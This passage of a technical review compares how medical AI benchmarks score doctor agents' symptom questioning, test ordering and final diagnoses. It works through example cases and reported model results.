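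A more serious problem than the formula's label is that it can reward stopping early, because it is the share of the set found per turn, multiplied by 20. If the doctor agent had made its diagnosis after two questions, knowing only how long the attacks last and what the pain is like, it would have three of the eight facts and would have ruled out none of the red flags, yet it would score 3/8 × 20/2 = 3.75. An ideal interview, which skips the questions about the mother and the job and collects all eight facts in seven questions, scores only 8/8 × 20/7 = 2.9.

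The 19 models scored between 0.52 and 0.81. The speed bonus is never less than 1, so a model that scored 0.81 found at most 81% of the necessary facts on average, and fewer if it stopped before the last turn.

**Redundancy.** This measure compares what the doctor agent found outside the minimum set with the set itself:

redundancy = weight of facts found outside the set / weight of all facts in the set

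A red flag has a weight of 3, a fact that helps define the condition (such as a key risk factor) has 2, and a minor supporting fact has 1. In the example, the mother's migraines and the office job are outside the set and add up to 3, while the set adds up to 19, so redundancy is 3/19, or 0.16. Lower is better, and the models scored between 0.83 and 1.55. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest score, but the facts it collected outside the set still weighed almost as much as the set itself.

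Oddly, the weights make the measure treat a safety question that is missing from the set as the most wasteful kind. If the doctor agent had also asked about loss of vision, a red flag not in the set, the redundancy would have doubled to 6/19, or 0.32. A question about a minor symptom would have added only a third as much.

The real consultations have a redundancy of only 0.03. Some of this advantage probably comes from the scoring method, because past consultations helped determine which facts count as necessary.

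**Question order.** Qiao and colleagues looked for pairs of question types that doctors almost always ask in the same order. They kept a pair as a rule if one type came before the other in at least 80% of the consultations containing both. The score is

order violations = pairs in the wrong order / all pairs

A question that the doctor agent never asks counts as infinitely late. Suppose there are four rules, one of which puts red flags before family history. If the doctor agent asks about family history but never about red flags, and follows the other three rules, it has broken one of the four rules and scores 0.25. The models scored between 0.11 and 0.35, compared with 0.013 for the real consultations.

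A pair doesn't count as a violation if the doctor agent asks neither question, so an agent that asks nothing should get a perfect 0. But Qiao and colleagues reported a score of 1.00, the worst possible, for a program that refused every consultation. They must have scored empty interviews by a rule that the formula leaves out.

A companion measure scores each turn by whether the doctor agent's next question is of a type that doctors would most probably ask at that point. The best model asked such a question in 55% of turns, and doctors in real consultations did so in 58.5%. Since even real doctors often ask something else, there is often more than one good next question, and a model shouldn't lose much for choosing another one.

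### Passing the history to another model

All the measures so far depend on someone's list of questions or facts, or on the order in which doctors usually ask. An indirect method avoids this by giving the conversation to a separate diagnosing model. If the doctor agent asked good questions, the second model should be able to make a diagnosis from the answers.

MedConsultBench does this after every turn. A small language model called DistilBERT reads the conversation so far and assigns a probability to each disease on a fixed list. The benchmark then calculates how uncertain these probabilities are, using entropy:

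H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the probability of a disease and the sum runs over all diseases on the list. Four equally likely diseases give an entropy of 2 bits, two give 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. (Qiao and colleagues don't specify the base of the logarithm; base 2 gives bits.) The information gain of a turn is the fall in entropy, with any rise counted as zero, and the score is the average over all turns:

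information gain per turn = (1/T) × Σ max(0, H before the turn − H after the turn)

Suppose DistilBERT starts with four equally likely causes of the headaches. The length of the attacks doesn't change these probabilities. The one-sided, throbbing pain leaves two equally likely causes, a gain of 1 bit. The sensitivity to light then raises the probability of migraine to 90%, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, a gain of 0.53. The answers about the mother and the job add nothing. The total gain is 1.53 bits over five turns, or 0.31 per turn. The last two questions lower the average, even though no list had marked them as useless.

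This is close to the view of diagnosis as revising probabilities, but the score measures how confident DistilBERT becomes, so a doctor agent gets the same credit if its questions make DistilBERT confident in the wrong disease. Qiao and colleagues ignore rises in entropy so as not to punish exploration, but this can inflate the score. If one answer raises the uncertainty from 1 bit to 2 and the next lowers it back to 1, the score records a gain of 1 bit even though the uncertainty is back where it started.

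The 19 models scored between 0.015 and 0.038, while the real consultations scored 0.28, more than seven times the best model. A gap that large may result as much from how DistilBERT processes the two kinds of conversation as from the questions themselves.

A simpler version would give each finished transcript to one fixed diagnosing model and check whether its diagnosis is correct, so that only the interviewer varies. Ravenda and colleagues did the reverse, giving one interviewer's transcripts to several diagnosing models. The simpler version solves the problem of false confidence, but a strong diagnosing model could make up for a poor interview by guessing well.

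### Why the scores can't be compared

The table shows the main symptom score of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Measure | Highest score | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Hospital | Grade for reported symptoms, 0 to 100 | 69.0 (GPT-4) | 52.6 to 68.4 |
| KlinikeBench | Must-ask coverage | 90.8% (GPT-5.6-sol) | 30.8% to 89.9% |
| ScanBench | Weighted checklist, 0 to 100 | 74.9 (Baichuan-M3) | 62.5 for the runner-up |
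| MedConsultBench | Completeness, 0 to 20 as printed | 0.81 (DeepSeek-R1-0528) | 0.52 to 0.80 |

The same invented consultation scored 66.7 with AI Hospital's method, 50% with KlinikeBench's, 62.5% with ScanBench's and 2.0 with MedConsultBench's. Because the score depends on the method, it would be wrong to conclude that GPT-5.6-sol collects symptoms better than Baichuan-M3.

Much of the difference comes from the length of the lists. A doctor agent with 90% coverage on a list of four or five topics misses one topic in every two or three cases. An agent that scores 75 on a list of 29 items misses about seven items per case but covers about 22, so it has done far more interviewing despite its lower score.

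A doctor agent that asks no questions can still score above zero in AI Hospital by writing down the opening complaint, but KlinikeBench gives no credit for this. The benchmarks also use different judges (GPT-4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-4.1), which apply different standards for when a doctor agent has covered a topic.

Two of these benchmarks tested GPT-5.1, both at medium reasoning effort. Its must-ask coverage in KlinikeBench was 89.6%, the third highest of 31 models. In MedConsultBench its completeness was 0.72, the tenth highest of 19. The benchmarks compared different sets of models, so the two ranks don't contradict each other, but a model's rank in one benchmark is a poor guide to its rank in another.

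### Do checklists reward thoroughness over expertise?

Medical educators have long objected that checklists in clinical examinations can give a student a higher mark than an experienced doctor who understands more. A doctor who recognises a familiar disease asks only what is needed to confirm it, while a student who works through every question in the textbook covers more of the checklist.

The objection applies to language models too, perhaps with more force, because developers can train a model on the checklist itself. Dou and colleagues tried this. When they rewarded a model only for its overall result, its checklist score rose steadily, but it also asked more redundant questions. In KlinikeBench, Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a very small model, on 1,235 successful consultations by larger models, and its must-ask coverage on 50 new cases rose from 39.7% to 77.5%. After further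 training, it raised all five must-ask topics in one case of a dangerously fast heart rhythm and met every other requirement, although some of what it told the patient was garbled. High coverage doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis either. DeepSeek-v4-pro raised 87.8% of the topics but diagnosed poorly in conversation.

Giving important questions more weight helps, but ScanBench's weights can't do much because about half of its items are critical. An average case has about 15 critical and 14 supplementary items. With weights of 2 and 1, an expert who asks about every critical item and nothing else scores 30 out of 44, or 68%, which is less than Baichuan-M3's 74.9. A short list such as KlinikeBench's helps more, since a doctor agent gains nothing by asking about topics beyond the four or five that clinicians consider indispensable. However, it also loses nothing by asking about them, as long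 as it has turns left.

Another reply is to penalise redundant questions. When Dou and colleagues deducted points from the whole consultation for repetition, their model repeated itself less, but its questions no longer followed logically from one another. Penalising individual exchanges worked better. A repeated question cut the reward for that exchange to about a tenth of its value, while a stiffly worded one reduced it by only about 10%. The model then repeated itself much less and kept its line of reasoning. However, this penalty is part of the training, and ScanBench's own inquiry score still mainly measures coverage.

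Repeating a question can be useful, since a patient may remember more the second time. MedConsultBench therefore separates repetitions that bring out new facts or clarify old ones from those that do neither, and reports the latter as bad repetitions.

The objection is weakest for red flags. In the invented consultation, an experienced doctor might have recognised migraine after three questions, but should still have asked whether any headache came on suddenly. Penalties for inefficiency can discourage this question. If the doctor is already 99% sure of migraine and puts the chance of a bleed at 1%, ruling out the bleed lowers the entropy by only 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for the question about the pain. Information gain doesn't reflect how much worse it is to miss a bleed than a migraine, so a benchmark that uses it still needs clinicians to specify which questions a doctor must never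 skip.

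## Scoring the choice of examinations

Most benchmarks score the doctor agent's choice of tests by comparing its orders with a reference list. This is harder than scoring symptoms, because one test can have many names and a good doctor may have sound reasons to skip a test on the list.

### Matching orders to the reference list

Doctors write "CBC", "full blood count" and "complete blood count" for the same test. Fan and colleagues had GPT-4 extract the test names from AI Hospital's 506 records and counted 769 different ones. At 3.5 tests per record, the set contains about 1,770 tests, so each name appears 2.3 times on average. Some of these names refer to the same test, since GPT-4 didn't fully standardise them.

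Panels, which are groups of measurements that a laboratory reports together, cause a different problem. Suppose the reference lists liver function tests and an abdominal ultrasound, and the doctor agent orders the ultrasound and three measurements from the liver panel (ALT, AST and bilirubin). A program that compares names matches only the ultrasound, for a recall of 1/2 and a precision of 1/4. A judge that recognises the panel scores both as 1.

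The score also depends on how much detail the benchmark requires. When the reference answer is "MRI of the pituitary gland with contrast", a benchmark that accepts "MRI" gives the agent credit without testing whether it knows which part of the body to scan, while one that requires the full wording fails a doctor who would have left the decision about contrast to the radiologist.

The benchmarks handle these problems differently. In AI Hospital, GPT-4 grades the tests in the agent's report for completeness, from "mostly incomplete" to "very complete", on the same four-step scale as the symptoms. This avoids having to match individual tests, but it also means they can't be counted.

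*Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedR-Bench, which is built from published case reports and matches examinations item by item. GPT-4o turns the agent's free-text request into a list, then decides which items match the reference. For the matching, Qiu and colleagues reuse a prompt they wrote for comparing reasoning steps. It counts an item as a match if it is merely "related to" something in the reference, so a chest X-ray could pass for a chest CT. They checked by hand how accurately GPT-4o compares reasoning steps (90%) and diagnoses (96%), but they describe no such check for examinations.

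ScanBench avoids the naming problem by having the agent choose from a menu. *Baichuan-M3* (Dou et al.) describes 38 categories, including routine blood tests, liver and kidney function, tumour markers, endoscopy and CT. This removes synonyms and makes each panel a single choice. However, CT appears to be one category for all parts of the body, so a head scan and an abdominal scan may count as the same choice. The menu also reminds the agent of tests it might not have thought of.

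KlinikeBench checks the log for the exact names of the required tools. Many of these are general commands, such as one for ordering a laboratory test, and the agent fills in which test to order. What the agent filled in is checked separately, and only where the clinicians set a condition on it. Without such a condition, an agent that ordered the wrong blood test would still meet the requirement.

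A scorer can also match requests against a list of accepted names for each test. In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a benchmark of clinical decisions, the accepted names for a complete blood count include "blood test", so a vague request counts as a request for that specific test. Pregnancy, flu and strep tests share a single category.

### One work-up marked in several ways

Fang and colleagues illustrate KlinikeBench with an encounter in which the doctor agent arranged abdominal imaging but completed only five of the eight required tool uses. Its recall is 5/8, or 63%, but it scores zero on the benchmark's gate, which requires all eight.

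To compare the scoring rules, suppose that all eight items were tests and that the agent also ordered one test outside the list. A second agent orders 20 tests, including all eight. ScanBench uses an F1 score that gives more weight to recall of essential tests, so assume that four of the eight tests are essential and four optional, and that the first agent ordered three essential and two optional ones. Dou and colleagues don't report the weights, so the table uses 2 for essential tests and 1 for optional ones.

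| Scoring rule | Six orders, five on the list | 20 orders, all eight on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 63% | 100% |
| Precision | 83% | 40% |
| Weighted F1, as in ScanBench | 74% | 57% |
| Completeness grade, as in AI Hospital | 33.3 or 66.7 | 100 |
| Gate, as in KlinikeBench | 0 | 1 |

The first agent's weighted F1 of 74% combines a recall of (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (4 × 2 + 4 × 1) = 8/12 with a precision of 5/6. If only one of its five correct orders had been an essential test, its weighted F1 would have been 63%, although its unweighted recall would be the same.

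The first agent scores higher only on precision and F1. The agent that ordered everything scores higher under the other rules, although a patient would probably prefer the first agent.

The gate is also harsher on cases with long lists. An agent with an independent 85% chance of completing each requirement passes 27% of cases with eight requirements, and under 5% of cases with 19, the longest list in KlinikeBench. The argument for the gate is that partial credit can hide a dangerous omission. An agent that always orders seven of eight tests has a recall of 88%, even if the missing one is always the test that would have found the disease. However, the gate fails an agent for any omission, including a harmless one.

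### MedR-Bench: one round of tests or several

Qiu and colleagues ran an experiment on test ordering using journal case reports published after July 2024, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. GPT-4o rewrote the reports as structured cases, 957 of which are used to test diagnosis. Of those, 491 involve a rare disease.

The doctor agent starts with the patient's history and physical examination, so it doesn't need to interview anyone. Another copy of GPT-4o has the test results and provides them on request. If the case report doesn't mention a test, GPT-4o replies that no information is available. The reference list consists of the tests in the case report.

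In one condition, the agent requests one list of examinations and then diagnoses. In the other, it can read the results and request more until it decides it has enough information. Qiu and colleagues call these further rounds unlimited when they discuss their findings, but their methods section sets a maximum of five. The table gives the average percentages.

| Model | Precision, one round | Recall, one round | Precision, several rounds | Recall, several rounds |
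|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.5 | 43.6 | 32.2 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 22.8 | 43.1 | 24.1 | 39.9 |
| Qwen-QwQ | 24.4 | 39.9 | 25.4 | 40.8 |
| o3-mini | 33.8 | 38.5 | 33.6 | 38.2 |
| Baichuan-M1 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 42.0 | 37.0 |

Although the matching rule was generous, even the best model, DeepSeek-R1, requested fewer than half of the recorded tests. Results for rare diseases were almost the same.

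The two measures together also show roughly how much each model ordered. The number of correct orders equals recall times the length of the reference list, and it also equals precision times the number of orders. Therefore

orders / length of the reference list = recall / precision

Dividing recall by precision gives an estimate of how many tests a model ordered for each test in the report. It is only an estimate because it uses averages over all cases and assumes that each order matches at most one test. The ratio is about 1.9 for Gemini (43.1/22.8) and about 0.9 for Baichuan-M1, a small medical model. Gemini therefore ordered about twice as many tests as Baichuan-M1, and its recall was five points higher. The F1 scores calculated from the averages are 40% for Baichuan-M1, 37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 30% for Gemini, so Baichuan-M1 ranks first despite having the lowest recall.

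With extra rounds, recall rose for only one model, by less than a point, and fell by about three points for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini. Extra rounds should have helped, because a biopsy often makes sense only after a scan has shown a lump, and an agent with a single round has to order both at once. Qiu and colleagues found that the models often got stuck in loops, asking again for results they already had or for tests that GPT-4o had already reported as unavailable. The fall in recall suggests that some models also requested fewer tests in the first round and did not make up the difference later, perhaps because their instructions warn against requesting too much. Most of the models still diagnosed somewhat better after several rounds.

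Qwen-QwQ dates from November 2024 and the other four models from January 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. The loops have persisted in some newer models. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, tested ten models with downloadable weights on emergency patients with chest pain and list repeated actions among the main problems. The limit was 20 steps per case. Two of the medical models, MedGemma-27B and Hulu-Med-30A3, typically took seven or eight steps, but took at least 19 in a quarter of the cases.

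### Examination scores in the other benchmarks

In AI Hospital, the single models, all from 2023 and 2024, scored between 22.1 (Baichuan-13B) and 40.8 (GPT-4) on examinations. GPT-4's score corresponds to an average grade of 2.2, slightly better than "partially complete". GPT-3.5 scored almost the same, 40.6, and scored higher than GPT-4 when Qwen-Max was the grader. Every model scored lower on examinations than on symptoms, partly because the patient volunteers some symptoms at the start but no test results. The team of three models that raised the symptom score to 80.3 reached 52.7 on examinations.

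Baichuan-M3 scored 72.1 on ScanBench's test-ordering stage, the highest of the models that Dou and colleagues compared. Its training had included a separate reward for this stage, as it had for symptom collection. The score is an F1 for choosing from a menu of 38 categories, which is easier than naming tests from memory.

Gemini-3.8-flash scored highest of the 31 models on KlinikeBench's gate, with 53.8%, just ahead of Gemini-3.7-flash (53.5%) and GPT-5.4 (53.2%). The mean was 27.9%. Newer models did not always do better, since GPT-6-astra reached only 39.3%. Good diagnosis did not reliably come with complete work-ups either. GPT-5.3-codex, for example, named the right disease in 84.4% of cases but used all the required tools in only 8.7%.

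Some of the required tools are not tests, so an agent that orders every necessary test but forgets a required referral fails the gate. The models therefore probably ordered all the necessary kinds of test more than 27.9% of the time. But the gate doesn't measure whether they chose the right laboratory test within a general command.

The step limit also affects this score. In Fang and colleagues' 50-case experiment, raising the limit from 32 to 45 steps increased the gate score of all five models, from 46% to 80% for Grok-4.7 but only from 66% to 68% for Gemini-3.8-flash.

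### More than one right work-up

A doctor who suspects a blood clot in the lung can look for it with a CT scan that uses contrast dye or with a scan that compares the flow of air and blood through the lungs. The doctor may prefer the second if the patient's kidneys might not tolerate the dye. If the reference lists only the CT, an agent that orders the other scan loses recall for the missing CT and precision for the extra scan, even though the scan it ordered would have found the clot.

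A reference list could treat the two scans as alternatives. KlinikeBench's clinicians could enter alternative diagnoses, but the gate requires every tool on the list. AI Hospital instructs its judge, GPT-4, to use its medical knowledge and weigh the importance of each point, so the judge may accept a sensible substitute. ScanBench's optional tests instead reduce the penalty for some omissions.

Over-testing is a problem for any score based on recall. AI Hospital's grade measures completeness, so extra tests don't lower it, and KlinikeBench's gate doesn't count them either. In real medicine, extra tests do harm. Laboratories usually set the normal range of a blood measurement so that about 5% of healthy people fall outside it, so a healthy person who has 20 independent measurements has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% chance of at least one abnormal result. Each abnormal result may lead to more tests, some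 of them risky.

This harm can go unnoticed in a simulated hospital. AI Hospital's rule for unrecorded tests can produce false normal results but never false alarms, so a doctor agent there could order 50 unnecessary tests without getting a false alarm to explain.

Precision penalises any requested test that is missing from the case report, whether or not it was wasteful. About 77% of Gemini's requests in MedR-Bench were not in the case reports. These included wasteful tests, good substitutes, and tests that the original doctors did but left out of the published report.

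The reference list can also be too long, because hospitals run routine tests at admission and before surgery, and many of these have nothing to do with finding the diagnosis. When Fan and colleagues had people mark 50 of AI Hospital's reports, the markers ignored such tests. GPT-4's instructions don't tell it to ignore them, but its examination scores for the same reports were within four points of the human ones, so the routine tests seem to have made little difference on average.

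### Charging for each test

Some benchmarks put a price on every test instead of comparing the orders with a list. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, did this for SDBench, which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated encounters. The calculation has three steps:

1. A language model translates each free-text order into the codes that American doctors use for billing. A complex investigation can get several codes.
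2. The program looks up each code in a 2023 price table from a large US health system. It found codes for over 98% of orders, and a language model estimated the price of the rest.
3. Each visit to the doctor adds $300. A series of questions and physical examinations counts as one visit, which ends when the agent orders a test.

The total is therefore

cost = $300 × visits + sum of the test prices

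In an invented example, the doctor agent asks four questions, then orders a blood count for $30 and a CT scan for $500. It asks one more question, orders a biopsy for $1,500 and gives a diagnosis. Each of the two rounds of questions costs $300, so the total is 2 × $300 + $30 + $500 + $1,500 = $2,630. The follow-up question costs as much as the first four together and ten times as much as the blood count. An agent that asked all five questions at the start would save $300. That saving is realistic if the patient would have to come back to answer the follow-up question, but not if the doctor can ask it at the bedside.

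Billing codes solve most of the naming problem, because synonyms map to the same code. More importantly, scoring no longer depends on which tests the original physician ordered. Any work-up that leads to the right diagnosis is acceptable, and a cheaper one is better. Cost means little without accuracy, because an agent that guesses immediately spends almost nothing.

Nori and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 diagnosed 78.6% of the cases correctly at an average cost of $7,850, while GPT-4o reached 49.3% at $2,745. Their system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors, one of whom vetoes expensive tests that are unlikely to reveal much. Using o3, it reached 79.9% at $2,397. About 70% of o3's spending had therefore bought no extra accuracy, though much of it would probably have raised a recall score.

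These models are from 2024 and 2025, and the savings on journal puzzles may not carry over to ordinary patient records. In experiments for a competing system, *GraphDx* (2026), MAI-DxO running on DeepSeek-V3 spent $1,497 per case on records from MIMIC-IV, a database of American hospital patients, while GraphDx spent $340. The comparison comes from GraphDx's developers.

Spending more can also be the right choice. In *MedAction* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B spent $841 per case on 100 hard cases and diagnosed 46% of them. After training in multi-step diagnosis, it spent $1,011 per case and diagnosed 70%. A score based only on cost would rate the model as worse after training.

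### What the price leaves out

Nori and colleagues use price as a stand-in for other burdens, such as how invasive a test is, how long the result takes and what insurance will pay for. Price often rises with these burdens, but there are many exceptions. A lumbar puncture, in which a doctor puts a needle into the lower back to draw fluid, can cost less than an MRI scan, which is less invasive. A CT scan costs the same for a child as for an 80-year-old, although the radiation matters much more for the child. A blood culture is cheap but can take days, which is too long if the patient is deteriorating.

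Local availability is not scored at all. SDBench's simulated hospital can perform any test at once, whereas a rural clinic may have to send a patient hours away for an MRI. Prices also vary by place. MedAction uses US Medicare fees and calls its cost estimates "directional" because costs depend on the institution, country and insurance plan. A doctor agent that looks economical at American prices may not be so in China or India.

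A test's price also doesn't reflect the value of what it might find. Suppose a scan costs $300, the patient has a 2% chance of a certain disease, and the scan detects 95% of cases. Doctors would have to scan about 53 such patients to find one case, at a cost of about $15,800. That may be well worth it for a tear in the aorta, which can kill within hours, and a waste of money for a harmless cyst, but the cost score is $300 per patient in both cases.

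EDBench-CP, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, addresses the last problem by reporting dangerous misses next to the cost. It contains 9,302 real emergency visits for chest pain from MIMIC-IV. The doctor agent sees the price of every test, based on Medicare rates, and pays for each order, including repeats. If the agent orders a test that the hospital never did, the program charges for it, replies that no result is available and flags the order. The number of flags is a rough measure of over-testing but, like precision, it also penalizes sensible alternatives.

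Wu and colleagues tested the models on 400 of the visits. In 139 of them, the main diagnosis was an emergency such as a heart attack, a torn aorta or a clot in the lung. The dangerous-miss rate is the share of these 139 visits in which the agent's diagnosis scored 1 or 2 out of 5. The table gives results for five of the ten models, working from text alone.

| Model | Average diagnosis score (1 to 5) | Median cost | Dangerous misses |
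|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.33 | $105 | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.25 | $374 | 24.5% |
| Hulu-Med-30A3 | 3.08 | $420 | 25.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.86 | $419 | 40.3% |
| Lingshu-32B | 2.73 | $326 | 45.3% |

Qwen3.8-27B looks best on accuracy and cost, but it missed about 42 of the 139 emergencies. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B missed about 34, and the tests it ordered typically cost more than three times as much. The difference of eight patients could be chance, but if it is real, the extra tests were probably worth their price. Ordering more expensive tests did not by itself prevent misses, since Qwen3.5-9B's tests cost even more and it missed 56.

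EDBench-CP's scores still don't account for delay, which matters a great deal in chest pain. Doctors often diagnose a heart attack by measuring troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, and repeating the test a few hours later to see whether the level has risen. The benchmark counts steps rather than hours, so waiting for the second troponin result takes one step, the same as an ECG that a nurse can record in minutes.

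## Scoring the final diagnosis

A final diagnosis can be hard to score, even though it looks easier to mark than an interview or a set of test orders because it is usually only a few words long. Doctors can name the same disease in several ways and at several levels of detail, and many patients have more than one disease.

Fan and colleagues describe a type of error in which GPT-4 focused on soft tissue swelling in the feet and overlooked the patient's diabetes. Suppose that in a similar case the physician recorded "type 2 diabetes with foot infection" and the doctor agent answers "soft tissue infection". The answer is half right. It might lead to suitable antibiotics, but nobody would treat the diabetes, which makes such infections worse and more likely to return.

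### Linking disease names to a classification

AI Hospital's automatic method extracts the diseases from the doctor agent's report and from the record, links each one to its standard entry in ICD-10 (the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases), and calculates precision, recall and F1 from the overlap. "High blood pressure" and "hypertension" should link to the same entry, so either wording counts.

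In the foot case, the score depends on how the program divides the physician's phrase. If it finds two diseases, type 2 diabetes and a skin infection, the doctor agent has named one of the two, so precision is 100%, recall is 50% and F1 is 67%. If the program treats the whole phrase as one complication of diabetes, the agent's diagnosis doesn't match it and F1 is 0.

The linking can also go wrong. *MSDIAGNOSIS* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) matches each name to an ICD-10 term by edit distance, the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other. This handles small spelling differences well but synonyms badly, since "heart attack" is closer to "panic attack" than to "myocardial infarction".

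### Credit at several levels of detail

ICD codes form a hierarchy, so a benchmark can give credit for an answer that is right in general but wrong in detail. *CLIBENCH* (Ma, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses the American version, ICD-10-CM, to mark diagnoses for 1,081 admissions to a Boston hospital. The models receive the admission record, test results and earlier diagnoses, and the answer key is the list of codes on the hospital's bill. A model may answer in codes or in words, and a program matches words to the code whose definition is closest in meaning, as measured by a small language model.

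The program then scores the answer at five levels, from the chapter (one of 21) down to the full code. The table applies this scoring to the foot case. It assumes that the hospital billed for type 2 diabetes with skin complications and for cellulitis (a spreading skin infection) of the left leg, and that the program links the doctor agent's answer to an unspecified skin infection. The last column gives GPT-4o's F1 over all admissions.

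| Level | Diseases in the record | Doctor agent's answer | F1 in this case | GPT-4o's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter | Endocrine and metabolic diseases; skin diseases | Skin diseases | 67% | 73.2% |
| Category group | Diabetes; skin infections | Skin infections | 67% | 55.3% |
| Category | Type 2 diabetes; cellulitis | Other local skin infections | 0% | 42.0% |
| Subcategory | Type 2 diabetes with other complications; cellulitis of a limb | Unspecified skin infection | 0% | 32.1% |
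| Full code | Type 2 diabetes with other skin complications; cellulitis of the left leg | Unspecified skin infection | 0% | 27.6% |

The average over the five levels is 27% for this case and 46.0% for GPT-4o.

The top level, the chapter, is too easy to be a good measure of diagnostic skill. Admissions in this set have 13 diagnoses on average, usually spread across several of the 21 chapters, so a model can do well by naming common kinds of disease. LLaMA 3.2 1B, a tiny model, scored 55.2% on chapters but only 5.3% on full codes. On full codes, models lose some marks over details that have little to do with diagnostic skill, such as whether an infection is in the left or right leg.

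The choice between scoring by chapter and scoring by full code can also change which model looks better. GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo at chapter level (70.4% vs. 67.2%) but lower on full codes (17.2% vs. 20.0%). Both models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Accepted alternatives and ranked lists

In KlinikeBench, the clinicians who wrote the cases decided which alternative diagnoses to accept. For the foot case, a clinician might accept "infected diabetic foot ulcer" but would probably reject "soft tissue infection" because it leaves out the diabetes, and that answer would then score zero. Someone who knows the case therefore decides how precise an answer has to be, though nobody can foresee every reasonable wording.

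Wang, Yang and Guo (2026), in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, compiled a list of accepted synonyms from standard medical vocabularies. Two people then marked the answers independently, without knowing which model had written them. Their agreement was 0.95, where 1 is perfect, but the task was easy because every case had one of only two diseases.

Many benchmarks let the doctor agent give a ranked list of diseases instead of just one. Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the right disease is among the first k on the list. Reciprocal rank is 1 if the right disease is first, 1/2 if it is second and 1/3 if it is third. For example, if the patient has a diabetic foot infection and the doctor agent lists it third, after soft tissue infection and gout, the agent's top-1 score is 0, its top-3 score is 1 and its reciprocal rank is 1/3.

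### Weighting by frequency and severity

MedConsultBench allows several correct diagnoses per case and gives them different weights. Qiao and colleagues calculate the weight of a disease as

weight = frequency × severity

Frequency is the percentage of past consultations with the same opening symptoms in which the patient had the disease. Severity is 0.9 for critical conditions, 0.6 for major ones and 0.3 for minor ones. The weight then shrinks with the disease's position in the doctor agent's list:

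score = sum of weight / log₂(rank + 1) over the correct diagnoses listed, divided by the same sum for an ideal list

A disease in first place keeps its whole weight, one in second place keeps 63% and one in fourth place 43%.

Suppose 30% of patients with a red, swollen foot have an infection and 10% have type 2 diabetes, and that both count as major. Their weights are 18 and 6, so an ideal list scores 18 + 6 × 0.63 = 21.8. If the program accepts "soft tissue infection" as a match for the infection, the doctor agent scores 18/21.8 = 0.83 even though it missed the diabetes.

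A model could score higher by adding guesses, because the formula doesn't penalize wrong diagnoses. For example, a list of infection, gout, a blood clot and type 2 diabetes scores (18 + 6 × 0.43)/21.8 = 0.94.

The name "Severity-Weighted Diagnostic Score" is also misleading, because severity can change a weight by a factor of three at most, while frequency can easily differ by a factor of fifteen. For example, a patient with chest pain might have both acid reflux (30% of such patients, minor) and a heart attack (2%, critical), which get weights of 9 and 1.8. A doctor agent that lists only the reflux scores 0.89. One that lists the heart attack first and the reflux second scores 0.74, so including the heart attack lowers its score.

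Qiao and colleagues partly make up for this with a separate F1 for "core" diagnoses, which include even rare life-threatening diseases. But the formula counts every answer outside the core set as an error, including a correct diagnosis of a non-core disease. If the foot infection is core and the diabetes is not, an agent that names both gets 67% and an agent that names only the infection gets 100%.

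The 19 models scored between 0.50 and 0.82 on the weighted ranking and between 0.45 and 0.76 on core F1. Gemini 3 Pro was best on both. The real consultations scored 0.95 on the weighted ranking but 0.73 on core F1, possibly because of the rule about non-core diagnoses.

The table collects the scores for "soft tissue infection" under each rule.

| Rule | Score | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
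| ICD-10 overlap (AI Hospital) | 67% or 0% | Whether the program splits the physician's phrase |
| Four-step grade (AI Hospital) | Probably 33.3, possibly 0 | How important the judge thinks the diabetes is |
| Five-level average (CliBench) | 27% | Which codes the hospital billed |
| Accepted alternatives (KlinikeBench) | Probably 0 | What the clinician entered |
| Top-1 accuracy | Probably 0 | Which synonyms count |
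| Weighted ranking (MedConsultBench) | 0.83 | How common each disease is |

### AI Hospital's two sets of scores

AI Hospital reports both an ICD-10 score and a GPT-4 grade for the same diagnoses. The grades run from "completely inconsistent" to "completely consistent" and convert to scores of 0, 33.3, 66.7 and 100, as they do for symptoms.

| Model | Graded score | F1 | Diseases named per case | Precision | Recall |
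|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-13B | 19.5 | 14.3 | 1.58 | 23.8 | 10.2 |
| HuatuoGPT-II-13B | 20.0 | 16.9 | 1.72 | 24.8 | 12.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.9 | 25.4 | 1.81 | 37.4 | 19.2 |
| HuatuoGPT-II-34B | 25.2 | 22.3 | 1.86 | 31.0 | 17.5 |
| Wenxin-4 | 26.2 | 25.9 | 2.50 | 31.4 | 22.0 |
| Qwen-Max | 26.5 | 29.6 | 1.77 | 43.4 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4 | 29.4 | 30.3 | 1.52 | 50.3 | 21.6 |

The two columns measure different things. For the grade, GPT-4 judges the diagnosis as a whole and weighs the importance of each point, so it can give some credit for a disease that is close to the right one and overlook a missing minor one. F1 gives no credit for a near miss and counts every disease equally, so a model that gets the reason for the visit wrong but mentions the patient's high blood pressure still scores above zero.

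The two weakest models score about three to five points higher on the grade than on F1, which near misses may explain. GPT-3.5 and HuatuoGPT-II-34B rank in opposite order on the two measures, though the difference between their grades is small enough to be chance. The two scores differ most when GPT-4 gets the whole patient file, with a grade of 58.9 and an F1 of 46.9.

An average grade also doesn't show how uneven the results are. Fan and colleagues reviewed 219 of the 506 cases (43%) in which GPT-4's diagnosis received the lowest grade. If no other cases received that grade, the remaining 287 averaged about 52, roughly halfway between "partially consistent" and "largely consistent".

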